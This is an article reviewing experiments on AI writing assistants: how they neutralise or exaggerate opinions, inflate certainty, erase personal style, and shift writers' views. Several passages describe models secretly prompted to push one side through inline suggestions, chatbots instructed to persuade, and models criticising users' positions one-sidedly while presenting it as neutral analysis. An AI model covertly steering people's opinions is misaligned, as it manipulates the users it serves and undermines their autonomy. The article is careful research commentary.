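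GPT-4o classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so a share of 30 percent in the control group would mean about 51 percent among heavy users. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. The light users' ratings were similar to the control group's.

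Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. But participants chose how much to rely on the model, and the study didn't ask their opinion on money beforehand. For example, 40 of 100 people might have no firm view. If 60 percent of them let the model do most of the writing, compared with 30 percent of the others, then 24 of the 42 heavy users (57 percent) would be undecided, compared with 40 percent of a control group. If undecided people wrote neutral essays, such essays would be 43 percent more common among heavy users than in the control group, even if the model had no effect on anyone. Comparing all 55 participants who had access to the model with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem.

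The model may well have contributed to the essays' neutrality, though. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the model's answer described the relationship as "complex and multifaceted", and a person who pastes in that answer has started a neutral essay.

### The same drafts revised by people and by models

In their second study, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students'.

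The researchers turned the texts into vectors, as in the experiments on sameness. The students' revisions moved the vectors a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and used more emotional words, both positive and negative.

One student had argued that the country wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude's "grammar edit" changed the argument:

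| Part of the argument | Student's draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready" | America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently |
| Tension during the transition | "lingering" | Lasts until production costs fall |

The edit swapped the two sides of the comparison, so the reason now supports self-driving cars and no longer fits the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a claim about production costs.

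The example shows that a supposed grammar edit can do this, but not that it often does. Claude had probably also received the expert's comments, which cover claims and evidence as well as wording, and so conflicted with the request to edit for grammar. When the models had only the draft and a request to revise it for grammar, the average shift in meaning was between 0.010 and 0.013. With the comments, it was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Even these larger averages are small, though they could still include a few drafts whose arguments were reversed.

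Abdulhai and colleagues also report large changes from "minimal edits", but the prompt in that condition was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that rewrote the whole essay was following instructions, so this condition isn't evidence about light editing.

### Changes in certainty

A single "perhaps" can matter a great deal to a scientist or a doctor, even though it hardly affects the vector that represents a text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase sentences reporting scientific findings, and another model judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty, depending on the model. Across the scientific and medical tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, a radiology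 report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

Adding an instruction to preserve certainty made increases in certainty less common, so that they were about as frequent as decreases, but around 40 percent of the rewrites still changed how certain the text sounded. These percentages are rough, because people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

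A writer might ask a second model to check an edit. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested such checks by planting one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 altered passages when the rest of the passage stayed the same, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence. The other three models tested also missed more changes in the reworded passages.

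Giving the models a short checklist that included certainty, frequency and scope cut DeepSeek's mistakes to 1 in 78. But Kaliutau didn't test whether the checklist also leads models to reject good paraphrases. Heavy rewording hides small changes in meaning, so a writer who wants to preserve the certainty of their claims can make checking easier by asking for less rewriting.

### AI-written peer reviews

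Students and paid volunteers may care less about their texts than professionals do, so for their third study Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. The detector Pangram had classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one fully human and one fully AI-generated review, and used GPT-4o to list up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

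About 14 percent of human reviews named poor clarity as a weakness, compared with 6 percent of AI-generated ones. AI-generated reviews praised reproducibility about twice as often as human reviews, but still in only 4 percent of cases. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. The paper's abstract gives this difference as a full point, but it is 0.3.

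Comparing reviews of the same papers rules out that AI-generated reviews covered better papers, but the reviewers themselves may have differed. People who have a model write their reviews may have read the paper less closely, or may be more generous anyway. The study also has no earlier drafts showing what these reviewers thought, so it can't establish that the model changed anyone's judgment.

### How readers see the writer

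A change in wording matters most if readers notice it and draw different conclusions about the writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), a series of experiments in which 2,939 British adults wrote about politics with and without AI.

In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each rated their agreement with three propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory, from 0 to 100. For each proposition, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's finished paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between the edited version and their own paragraph.

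Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of cases, preferred their own in 16 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version to save effort. Just over half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better.

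Next, 10,017 readers judged the paragraphs on 29 qualities without being told that AI might be involved. The main comparison left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, since they would be unlikely to send the AI version. All 29 judgments shifted significantly, including these:

| Readers' impression, from 0 to 100 | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of the paragraph | +23.4 |
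| Writer's optimism | +9.6 |
| Clarity of the paragraph | +9.5 |
| Writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| Extremity of the writer's opinion | +4.5 |
| Writer's anger | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were richer, more likely to be native English speakers and much better educated when the writers used AI. The odds of readers placing a writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI. For example, if readers would otherwise guess half the time that a writer had a degree, with AI they would guess that about 84 percent of the time.

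The changes were smaller when the model had more material from the writer. Readers rated 20 qualities from 0 to 100, and the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the reasons. The average fell to 6.0 when the model improved a finished paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way.

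Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. This is important evidence that the changes were distortions, rather than AI better conveying opinions that people struggle to put into words. It also casts doubt on the writers' own belief that the AI version represented them better.

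Writers welcomed some of the changes. On average, they gave 81 out of 100 for whether they would be okay with AI making their writing seem clearer, but only 35 for making their political opinions seem more extreme. Many still approved paragraphs that made their opinions seem more extreme.

### Warnings, a prompt and reranking

Writers might accept distortion because they don't know about it. Röttger and colleagues tested this with another 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Depending on the group, the warning said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the warnings reliably affected how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. A more specific warning might work better, because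 a general one doesn't show writers which sentence to change.

The researchers then tried to change the assistant's output in an experiment with 769 writers. First, they added 113 words to the model's prompt, explaining the problem and asking it not to distort the writer's position. AI made the writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without this addition and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

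A method called reranking worked better. The assistant wrote ten versions of each paragraph, and a model trained on the earlier readers' ratings predicted what position from 0 to 100 readers would see in each. A second model used the writer's list of reasons to predict what position readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. For each version, the software calculated

δ = |predicted position of the AI version − 50| − |predicted position of the writer's own text − 50|

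A positive δ means the AI version seems more extreme than the writer's own text would, and a negative δ means it seems more moderate. For each version, the software multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative, then chose the version with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to seeming more extreme or more moderate.

Suppose the predicted position of the writer's own text is 70, which is 20 points from the middle. Three AI versions have predicted positions of 82, 74 and 65, so their values of δ are 12, 4 and −5. The weighted results are 8.3, 2.8 and 2.2, and the software picks the version at 65 because its result is the lowest. The version at 74 is closer to the writer's position, but the weight is larger for a paragraph that is slightly too extreme than for one that is slightly too moderate.

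Reranking reduced the shift toward extremity by about 55 percent, from 7.4 to 3.4 points. However, writers preferred the AI paragraph in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent, probably because reranking also removed things they liked. The gains in confidence and clarity both shrank by about 27 percent, since readers who find a paragraph more extreme tend to find it clearer and its writer more confident. A company that adopted reranking would have an assistant that was more faithful to writers' views but that fewer people wanted to use. More accurate predictions might make this tradeoff smaller, since the two models were off by an average of 6 and 9 points.

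### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They gave 802 readers 20 pence in each round of a game and let them send any of it to the writer of a paragraph. Readers knew the writer would receive triple what they sent and could return some of it, so sending more was a sign of trust. In another experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading paragraphs about them.

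Both experiments used pairs of paragraphs by the same writer, one written without AI and one with its help. Half the pairs came from those in which AI had changed readers' impressions least, and half from those in which it had changed them most.

| Pairs of paragraphs | Extra money sent to AI-assisted writers | Extra shift toward the AI paragraph's position |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.56p | 1.41 points out of 100 |
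| Small change in impressions | 0.58p | No significant difference |
| Large change in impressions | 2.49p | 2.87 points |

The researchers take this to mean that distortion itself causes the effects. But they counted improvements in clarity and informativeness as distortion, and AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. The pairs with a large change therefore probably contained worse human paragraphs, which readers may have had good reason to find less convincing. Comparing several AI versions of the same paragraph would separate the effect of distortion from that of a weak original.

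### Why one study found neutrality and the other extremity

Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme. The tasks explain part of this difference. In the first study, the essay question was open, and participants could ask the model about it without taking a side. In the second, on political opinions, the model always received the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, and most of these gave it a position to argue for. A model may argue for a given position more forcefully than the writer would.

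The two studies also measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues had a model classify which side an essay took, while Röttger and colleagues had people rate how extreme the writer seemed. The three-way classification would miss a paragraph that became more extreme without changing sides. Röttger and colleagues also compared each writer's AI version with the same person's own text, so undecided people relying more on AI can't explain their result. That makes their finding the stronger of the two, at least for people who already know what they think.

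Instructions can also change the direction of the effect. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When asked only to polish a paragraph, no model added unsupported qualifications or softened more than about a tenth of the claims. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38 percent of the claims and retracted another 7.9 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 percent and retracted 0.4 percent.

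Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected overstated claims, but that most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant. An author who asks for help with reviewers may therefore get a more accurate paper, but has to check whether each change is justified.

### Whether software can still identify the writer

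An edited text can keep its meaning and still stop sounding like the person who wrote it. Sourati and colleagues had found that rewriting weakened the clues to a writer's personality, age and values. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether software could still tell which person had written a text. They call their measure the Idiolect Erasure Rate (IER), after the word for one person's habitual way of using language:

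IER = accuracy on original texts − accuracy on rewritten texts

In the main test, a program called LUAR turned each text into a vector that mainly represents its style. It averaged the vectors of each writer's known texts and attributed each new text to the writer with the closest average. For 200 blog posts by 50 people, LUAR identified the writers of 163 originals, or 81.5 percent. After an assistant rewrote the posts for clarity and professionalism, it identified the writers of 30, or 15 percent. The IER is the difference between these rates, 66.5 percentage points. Random guessing would get about four posts right, so the rewritten posts kept a little of their writers' style.

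| Kind of text | Writers | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after rewriting | IER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 points |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 points |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 point |

The rate for news may be low because each journalist covered a fixed subject, so the program could still identify them by topic even if their style had changed. The rate also depends on the program. One that counted words and short strings of letters was about as accurate as LUAR on the originals but lost only 38.5 points on the blogs. With light edits to grammar and spelling, it lost 5 points.

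Malik and Awan mainly used a very small model as the assistant, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash gave similar rates on the blogs, 58.5 and 60.5 points. Most of the loss remained even when the assistant was asked to preserve the writer's voice. Some people may welcome that loss. For example, an employee who complains anonymously might not want the company to recognize their style.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, describes what newer models change. When GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved 300 personal stories, contractions fell by an average of 31 percent and commas rose by 67 percent. Words such as "because" became rarer, and phrases such as "looking back" became more common, so the narrators seemed to be reflecting on events instead of living through them. A request to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average size of the changes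 by 32 percent.

A high IER doesn't necessarily mean that the writer's style is gone, because LUAR had learned each person's style only from unassisted texts. Someone who reads a colleague's AI-edited emails every day might learn to recognize them. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested whether a program could similarly learn to detect hostility in polished text. They had small open models polish online comments, then trained the program to judge from the polished text how hostile the original had been. When Llama 3.1 8B did the polishing, this training recovered only 39 percent of the accuracy lost to polishing, because mild and hostile comments had become nearly identical. For example, a prediction that "some drunk moron" would start another incident became a calm remark that another incident was only a matter of time. Qwen3 14B changed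 only about 10 percent of the words and preserved nearly all the signs of hostility.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies, and wrote other texts alone. Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style, but the edited drafts were still closer to the AI's style than to the person's unassisted writing. Participants rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style.

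## Experiments on whether suggestions change the writer's opinions and values

People often work out what they think as they write, so an assistant that suggests sentences along the way could change the writer's opinions as well as the text. To test this, researchers have people write with an assistant that favors one side of an issue. They then survey the writers about their own views, because a writer may approve a paragraph that misstates their opinion and still hold that opinion.

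### A question about social media

Earlier work had shown that biased suggestions could affect reviews of films and restaurants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large test on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest received inline suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted, without showing the writers, to argue that social media was good for half of this group and bad for the other half. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer stopped typing.

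People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Convenience explains some of this, since the fastest writers' posts favored the assistant's side most. But the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task also favored it.

In the survey afterward, 35 percent of the control group said that social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant had praised it. Both assistants shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half as much as they shifted the posts (0.5). So people seem to have written some things with the assistant that didn't change their minds.

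Few participants noticed the bias, especially when they agreed with it. Among people whose views the assistant supported, 10 percent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those whose views it contradicted.

One weakness of the experiment is that Jakesch and colleagues didn't record participants' opinions beforehand. They worried that people would feel bound by an earlier answer, so they asked at the end what participants had believed before the task. Those answers also leaned toward the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. With about 500 people in each group, the groups' earlier opinions would rarely differ that much by chance, so the task probably changed how people remembered or reported them. If the groups did differ beforehand, though, that would explain much of the apparent shift.

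### Opinions recorded weeks earlier

The same team addressed this problem in a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

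In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favor of testing. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* explains that opinions were measured on a five-point scale, where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. People who received suggestions were, on average, nearly half a point more favorable to testing than the control group. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one point, or that one in eight went from no to yes.

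In the second experiment, researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and a GPT-4 assistant argued the liberal or the conservative side, depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who had the assistant shifted toward its side, while the control group's did not. This is much better evidence of a change of opinion than the 2023 experiment could provide.

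The first experiment also included people who read the assistant's arguments as a list and then wrote without suggestions. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who had the inline suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influenced people partly by getting them to include its viewpoint in their own text. However, the list came before the writing and was the same for everyone, while the suggestions arrived one at a time and fitted what the person had just typed. The suggestions may have shifted opinions more because people paid more attention to them.

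About 30 percent of the participants with inline suggestions accepted none, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. If they shifted as much as everyone else's, accepting biased text can't be the main cause of the shift. But in Williams-Ceci's own words, attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could also mean only that the average shifted with these participants included, which is a weaker claim.

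Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations, which the experiments weren't designed to tell apart. People who have written that the death penalty should be illegal may adjust their opinion to avoid contradicting themselves. They may instead infer their opinion from what they wrote, especially if they had no firm view. Or the suggestions may bring to mind arguments against the death penalty that are still fresh when people take the survey. Only this last explanation easily accounts for a change of opinion in someone who rejected every suggestion and wrote nothing in favor of the suggested position.

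### Judging suggestions before having ideas

*Reactive Writers* describes Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1980s account of writing, in which a writer starts by searching memory for something to say about the topic. The account divides the work among a proposer, which comes up with ideas; a translator, which puts them into words; a transcriber, which gets them onto the page; and an evaluator, which judges the result. An inline suggestion is already in words, so the writer can start by evaluating it.

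The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then watch a replay right afterward and explain what they had been thinking. Many had begun with their own memories, such as a wife who lost friends over political arguments online, but then a suggestion appeared. One participant recalled, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The paper calls the resulting process "reactive writing". A suggestion draws the writer's attention, the writer decides whether they agree with it, and they then adapt it with their own wording or examples. The standard for agreement was often low. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Even people who disliked the suggestions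 sometimes wrote counterarguments to them, which kept the assistant's topic in the essay.

Most participants felt fully in control because they could reject or change anything. One said the assistant had no influence because "I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But writers who can reject a suggestion still can't compare it with the ideas they would have had a few seconds later without it.

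The researchers also reanalyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took 31 percent of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers calculated that the control group's pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions, so people probably spent much of the extra time reading and judging the suggestions.

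People who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. If 20 percent of people would otherwise mention bullying, for example, that increase would raise the share to about 50 percent. When only the words people typed themselves were counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the share from 20 to 29 percent.

These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions were based on what the person had already written, so someone already writing about bullying was more likely to get a suggestion about bullying. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since the researchers in 2023 assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favorable one devoted more to global connections.

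Writers have always reacted to other people's ideas, but an AI assistant can offer a new one every time they pause for two seconds. *Reactive Writers* recommends showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting suggestions that might change the topic or opinion in a sidebar. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This habit is sensible, and researchers could easily test it by giving some people five minutes alone before the suggestions begin.

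### A conversation that briefly shifted values

A chatbot may also influence someone who talks through a problem with it before writing, even if it takes no side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The model had instructions to help them reason and not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

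After each piece of advice, participants rated how much 19 short descriptions of people resembled them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, to show what mattered more to that person than other things, and grouped the answers into four kinds of values. Openness covers independence and new experiences, self-enhancement covers success and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers care for others. The main score was

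personal focus = (4·openness + 3·self-enhancement)/7 − (conservation + self-transcendence)/2

where the 4 and 3 are the numbers of descriptions for each kind of value. A positive score means that personal values outweigh social ones.

Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked with a model moved toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The typical session took 29 minutes, so the shift faded quickly.

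Self-enhancement rose by a little over half a point, which by itself adds about 0.24 to the score. Much of the rest came from a fall in self-transcendence relative to the other ratings, because people's raw ratings for caring about others barely changed while their ratings in general went up. So the conversations seem to have made success more important to people for a few minutes without making them care noticeably less about others.

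It is also unclear whether conversation itself caused the shift. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, and the models, unlike the text, could raise new considerations. A control group that read a transcript of someone else's conversation would help separate these causes. Participants did take something specific from their conversations, since their advice shared more words with their own chat than with another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma.

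### Whether warnings help

In the second autocomplete experiment, some people were told before writing that the assistant was biased, and others were told afterward. Telling them didn't measurably reduce the shift in either group's opinions. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Röttger and colleagues' warnings also didn't make writers edit AI paragraphs more often, but that experiment was about how readers would see the writers, not whether the writers changed their minds.

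A warning did reduce the influence of chatbots that were openly trying to persuade people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a four-sentence lesson explaining that language models can sound convincing, make mistakes, follow instructions to persuade or manipulate, and emphasize one side of an issue. The lesson cut the change in people's views by about 48 percent. Adding which side the model would argue to the lesson made no further detectable difference.

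Pooled that way, the reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But some people would have moved back toward the middle of the scale even without any persuasion, and the lesson couldn't have prevented that. It may therefore have blocked more than 48 percent of the persuasion itself.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why only one warning worked.

| | Inline suggestions | Persuasive chatbot |
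|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Continued the person's own sentences | Argued with the person for at least three exchanges |
| Which side it took | A fixed side for each topic, whatever the writer thought | The side opposite the person's, unless they were near the middle |
| Content of the warning | The assistant is, or was, biased | Models can be told to persuade and may show one side |
| Timing of the warning | Before or after writing | Before the conversation |
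| Effect of the warning | No reduction found | Reduction of about half |

A person who has read the lesson can recognize a chatbot's counterargument as an attempt to persuade them. A suggestion that finishes their own sentence looks less like an argument, and they may only ask whether it is true. The 2023 experiment showed that people find it even harder to be suspicious of a suggestion they agree with. Another disadvantage of the debriefing was that people received it after they had written the essay.

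The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial benefit from the warnings. Suppose its 1,097 participants were split equally among a control group and three groups that used the assistant with no warning, a warning before or a warning after. If the unwarned group shifted by 0.4 points and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the experiment would have about a 65 percent chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halved the shift. The result is good evidence that the warnings don't protect people completely, but weaker evidence that they don't help at all. A fairer comparison would give people the same lesson before both kinds of task.

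Distrust of an AI can make people less likely to accept correct information from it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's ability to persuade people with economic misconceptions to accept the consensus view among economists. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

Another approach is to show people an assistant's values before they write. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey, such as how important family, work and religion are, and charted its answers. They then had 149 people from India and the United States write two short texts with inline suggestions. The assistant supplied 36.4 percent of the text for people who saw no chart and 23.8 percent for those who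 saw the chart at the start.

Reliance did not fall significantly in the two groups that answered the survey themselves first, including the one that saw a direct comparison, although the researchers expected the chart to work better if people could compare the model's values with their own. The significant result is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated each person's two texts as independent. If the amounts of AI text in the two had a correlation of 0.5, the result would narrowly miss the researchers' threshold for significance.

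Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart, so people who saw it may have become more cautious about the assistant in general. Gao and colleagues didn't measure opinions, and using fewer suggestions may not protect a writer's opinions from change. If reading a suggestion is enough to change someone's mind, the writer would have to switch suggestions off to avoid the effect.

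### From engineered bias to ordinary assistants

The autocomplete experiments show what an assistant could do if its maker wanted to promote an opinion. They are weaker evidence about ordinary products, because the researchers had to make an effort to keep the suggestions biased. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3's suggestions began to match the views of writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, an assistant may mostly help people with firm opinions say what they already think, but it has less of a position to follow when the writer is undecided.

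A test of newer models supports this distinction. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They first forced each model to choose between two answers to each question several times, and counted its usual choice as its own side. They then asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question as a hypothetical scenario, or advise a user who faced the decision and leaned one way.

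Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive numbers for the side the tested model had chosen. Let a be the score when the request favors that side and b the score when it favors the other. Then

influence of the model's side = (a + b)/2

influence of the request = (a − b)/2

If the replies always take the side the user requests, they score 4 and −4, which gives 0 for the model's own influence and 4 for the request's. If they always take the model's side regardless of the request, both score 4, which gives 4 for the model's influence and 0 for the request's. Scores of 3 and −1 give 1 for the model's influence and 2 for the request's, so the replies mostly follow the request but lean toward the model's side.

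When asked to argue for a given side, all six models did so almost perfectly. The request's influence averaged 3.87, and the models' own influence was almost zero. This is reassuring for people who want a draft of an opinion they already hold. When users asked for help thinking about a question, the models followed them less closely and differed a great deal from one another. On public policy, GPT, Qwen and Ministral mostly followed the user's leaning, Grok argued more for its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 percent of replies.

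In the hypothetical scenarios, the replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46 percent of the time when that position conflicted with the model's own side, and 16 percent when it matched. About 85 percent of the critical replies didn't present any view as the model's own, so a user might take them for neutral analysis. But the test had no human users, so it couldn't measure whether biased replies change anyone's mind. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary conversations, with no instruction to persuade, had effects too small to detect.

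Naaman argues that small effects could matter politically, since a shift of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. But the experiments measured survey answers, and a person whose answer on fracking moves from 2 to 2.5 may still vote the same way. To change an election result, many voters would also have to write about the same issue with assistants that leaned the same way. This could happen if the maker of a widely used product gave it a political slant, but the effects of several products with different slants might partly cancel out.

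Neither autocomplete study measured opinions again after the writing session, so we don't know how long the changes last. The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from chatbots. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats designed to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. People who use a writing assistant every day might be influenced a little each time, or they might learn to recognize and discount its tendencies.

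## Experiments on ownership, memory and skill

Even when an assistant doesn't change a writer's opinions, it can affect how much the text feels like their own, how much of it they remember, and how well they later write without help. Most experiments have measured ownership, because that takes only a few questions at the end of a session. Measuring a change in skill takes longer, because people have to write again without the assistant.

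### How researchers measure ownership

Psychological ownership is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked people four questions after each text: how much ownership they felt over the content, how responsible they felt for it, how personally connected they felt to it, and how emotionally connected. People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average of their four answers was their ownership score.

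Someone who answers 6, 7, 4 and 3 gets a score of 5, and so does someone who answers 4, 3, 6 and 7, although the first person feels fully responsible for a text they don't care much about and the second feels attached to a text they wouldn't take responsibility for. Other studies use a single question, such as whom the text should belong to, which is simpler but doesn't separate these feelings.

### The ghostwriter effect

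In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023). Each person wrote one postcard alone, edited up to 30 words of one written by GPT-3, chose one from three written by GPT-3, and received one with no say in its text. They then uploaded the postcards to a blog-style website and filled in a blank author field.

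People felt that the AI postcards belonged more to the AI than to them, and being able to edit or choose made no significant difference. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field, and most gave their own name. One participant explained that people would be offended if they thought the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write.

The design of the form seems to matter a great deal. In a second experiment that December, 96 people received AI-written postcards and chose the authors from a menu that included the AI. This time 71 of them (74 percent) credited it. Some people in the first experiment may have left the AI out because they never thought of listing a program as an author, not to hide its role.

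The second experiment also presented some of the postcards as the work of a human ghostwriter called Sasha, whom 79 people credited. Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the AI significantly less often than Sasha, with a test statistic of 31.92. But they used McNemar's test, whose statistic can't be larger than the difference between the two counts, which is 8. The evidence that people credit an AI ghostwriter less often than a human one is therefore weak. Nobody received the postcards, so the experiments also can't show what people would do if a real friend were going to read them.

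### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better-designed suggestions could preserve ownership. Their 176 participants each wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same model presented as a writing coach. Half of the participants also submitted a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o summarized the style of each sample in five points and used them to make its suggestions sound more like the participant.

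People's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposals than for the emails, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letters, even though they wrote about 70 percent of the words themselves. The assisted texts took about 0.9 points less mental effort on a seven-point scale, and their quality was similar or slightly lower. Everyone wrote the email alone and the other texts with help, so the kind of text could explain part of the fall in ownership.

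Matching the writer's style raised ownership by an average of 0.43 points. That average includes the email, which had no suggestions to match to the writer's style. The table shows each text separately, using simple averages of the published subgroup scores.

| Text | Ownership without style matching | Ownership with style matching |
|---|---|---|
| Email, no AI | 5.59 | 5.70 |
| Proposal, ordinary suggestions | 4.44 | 4.78 |
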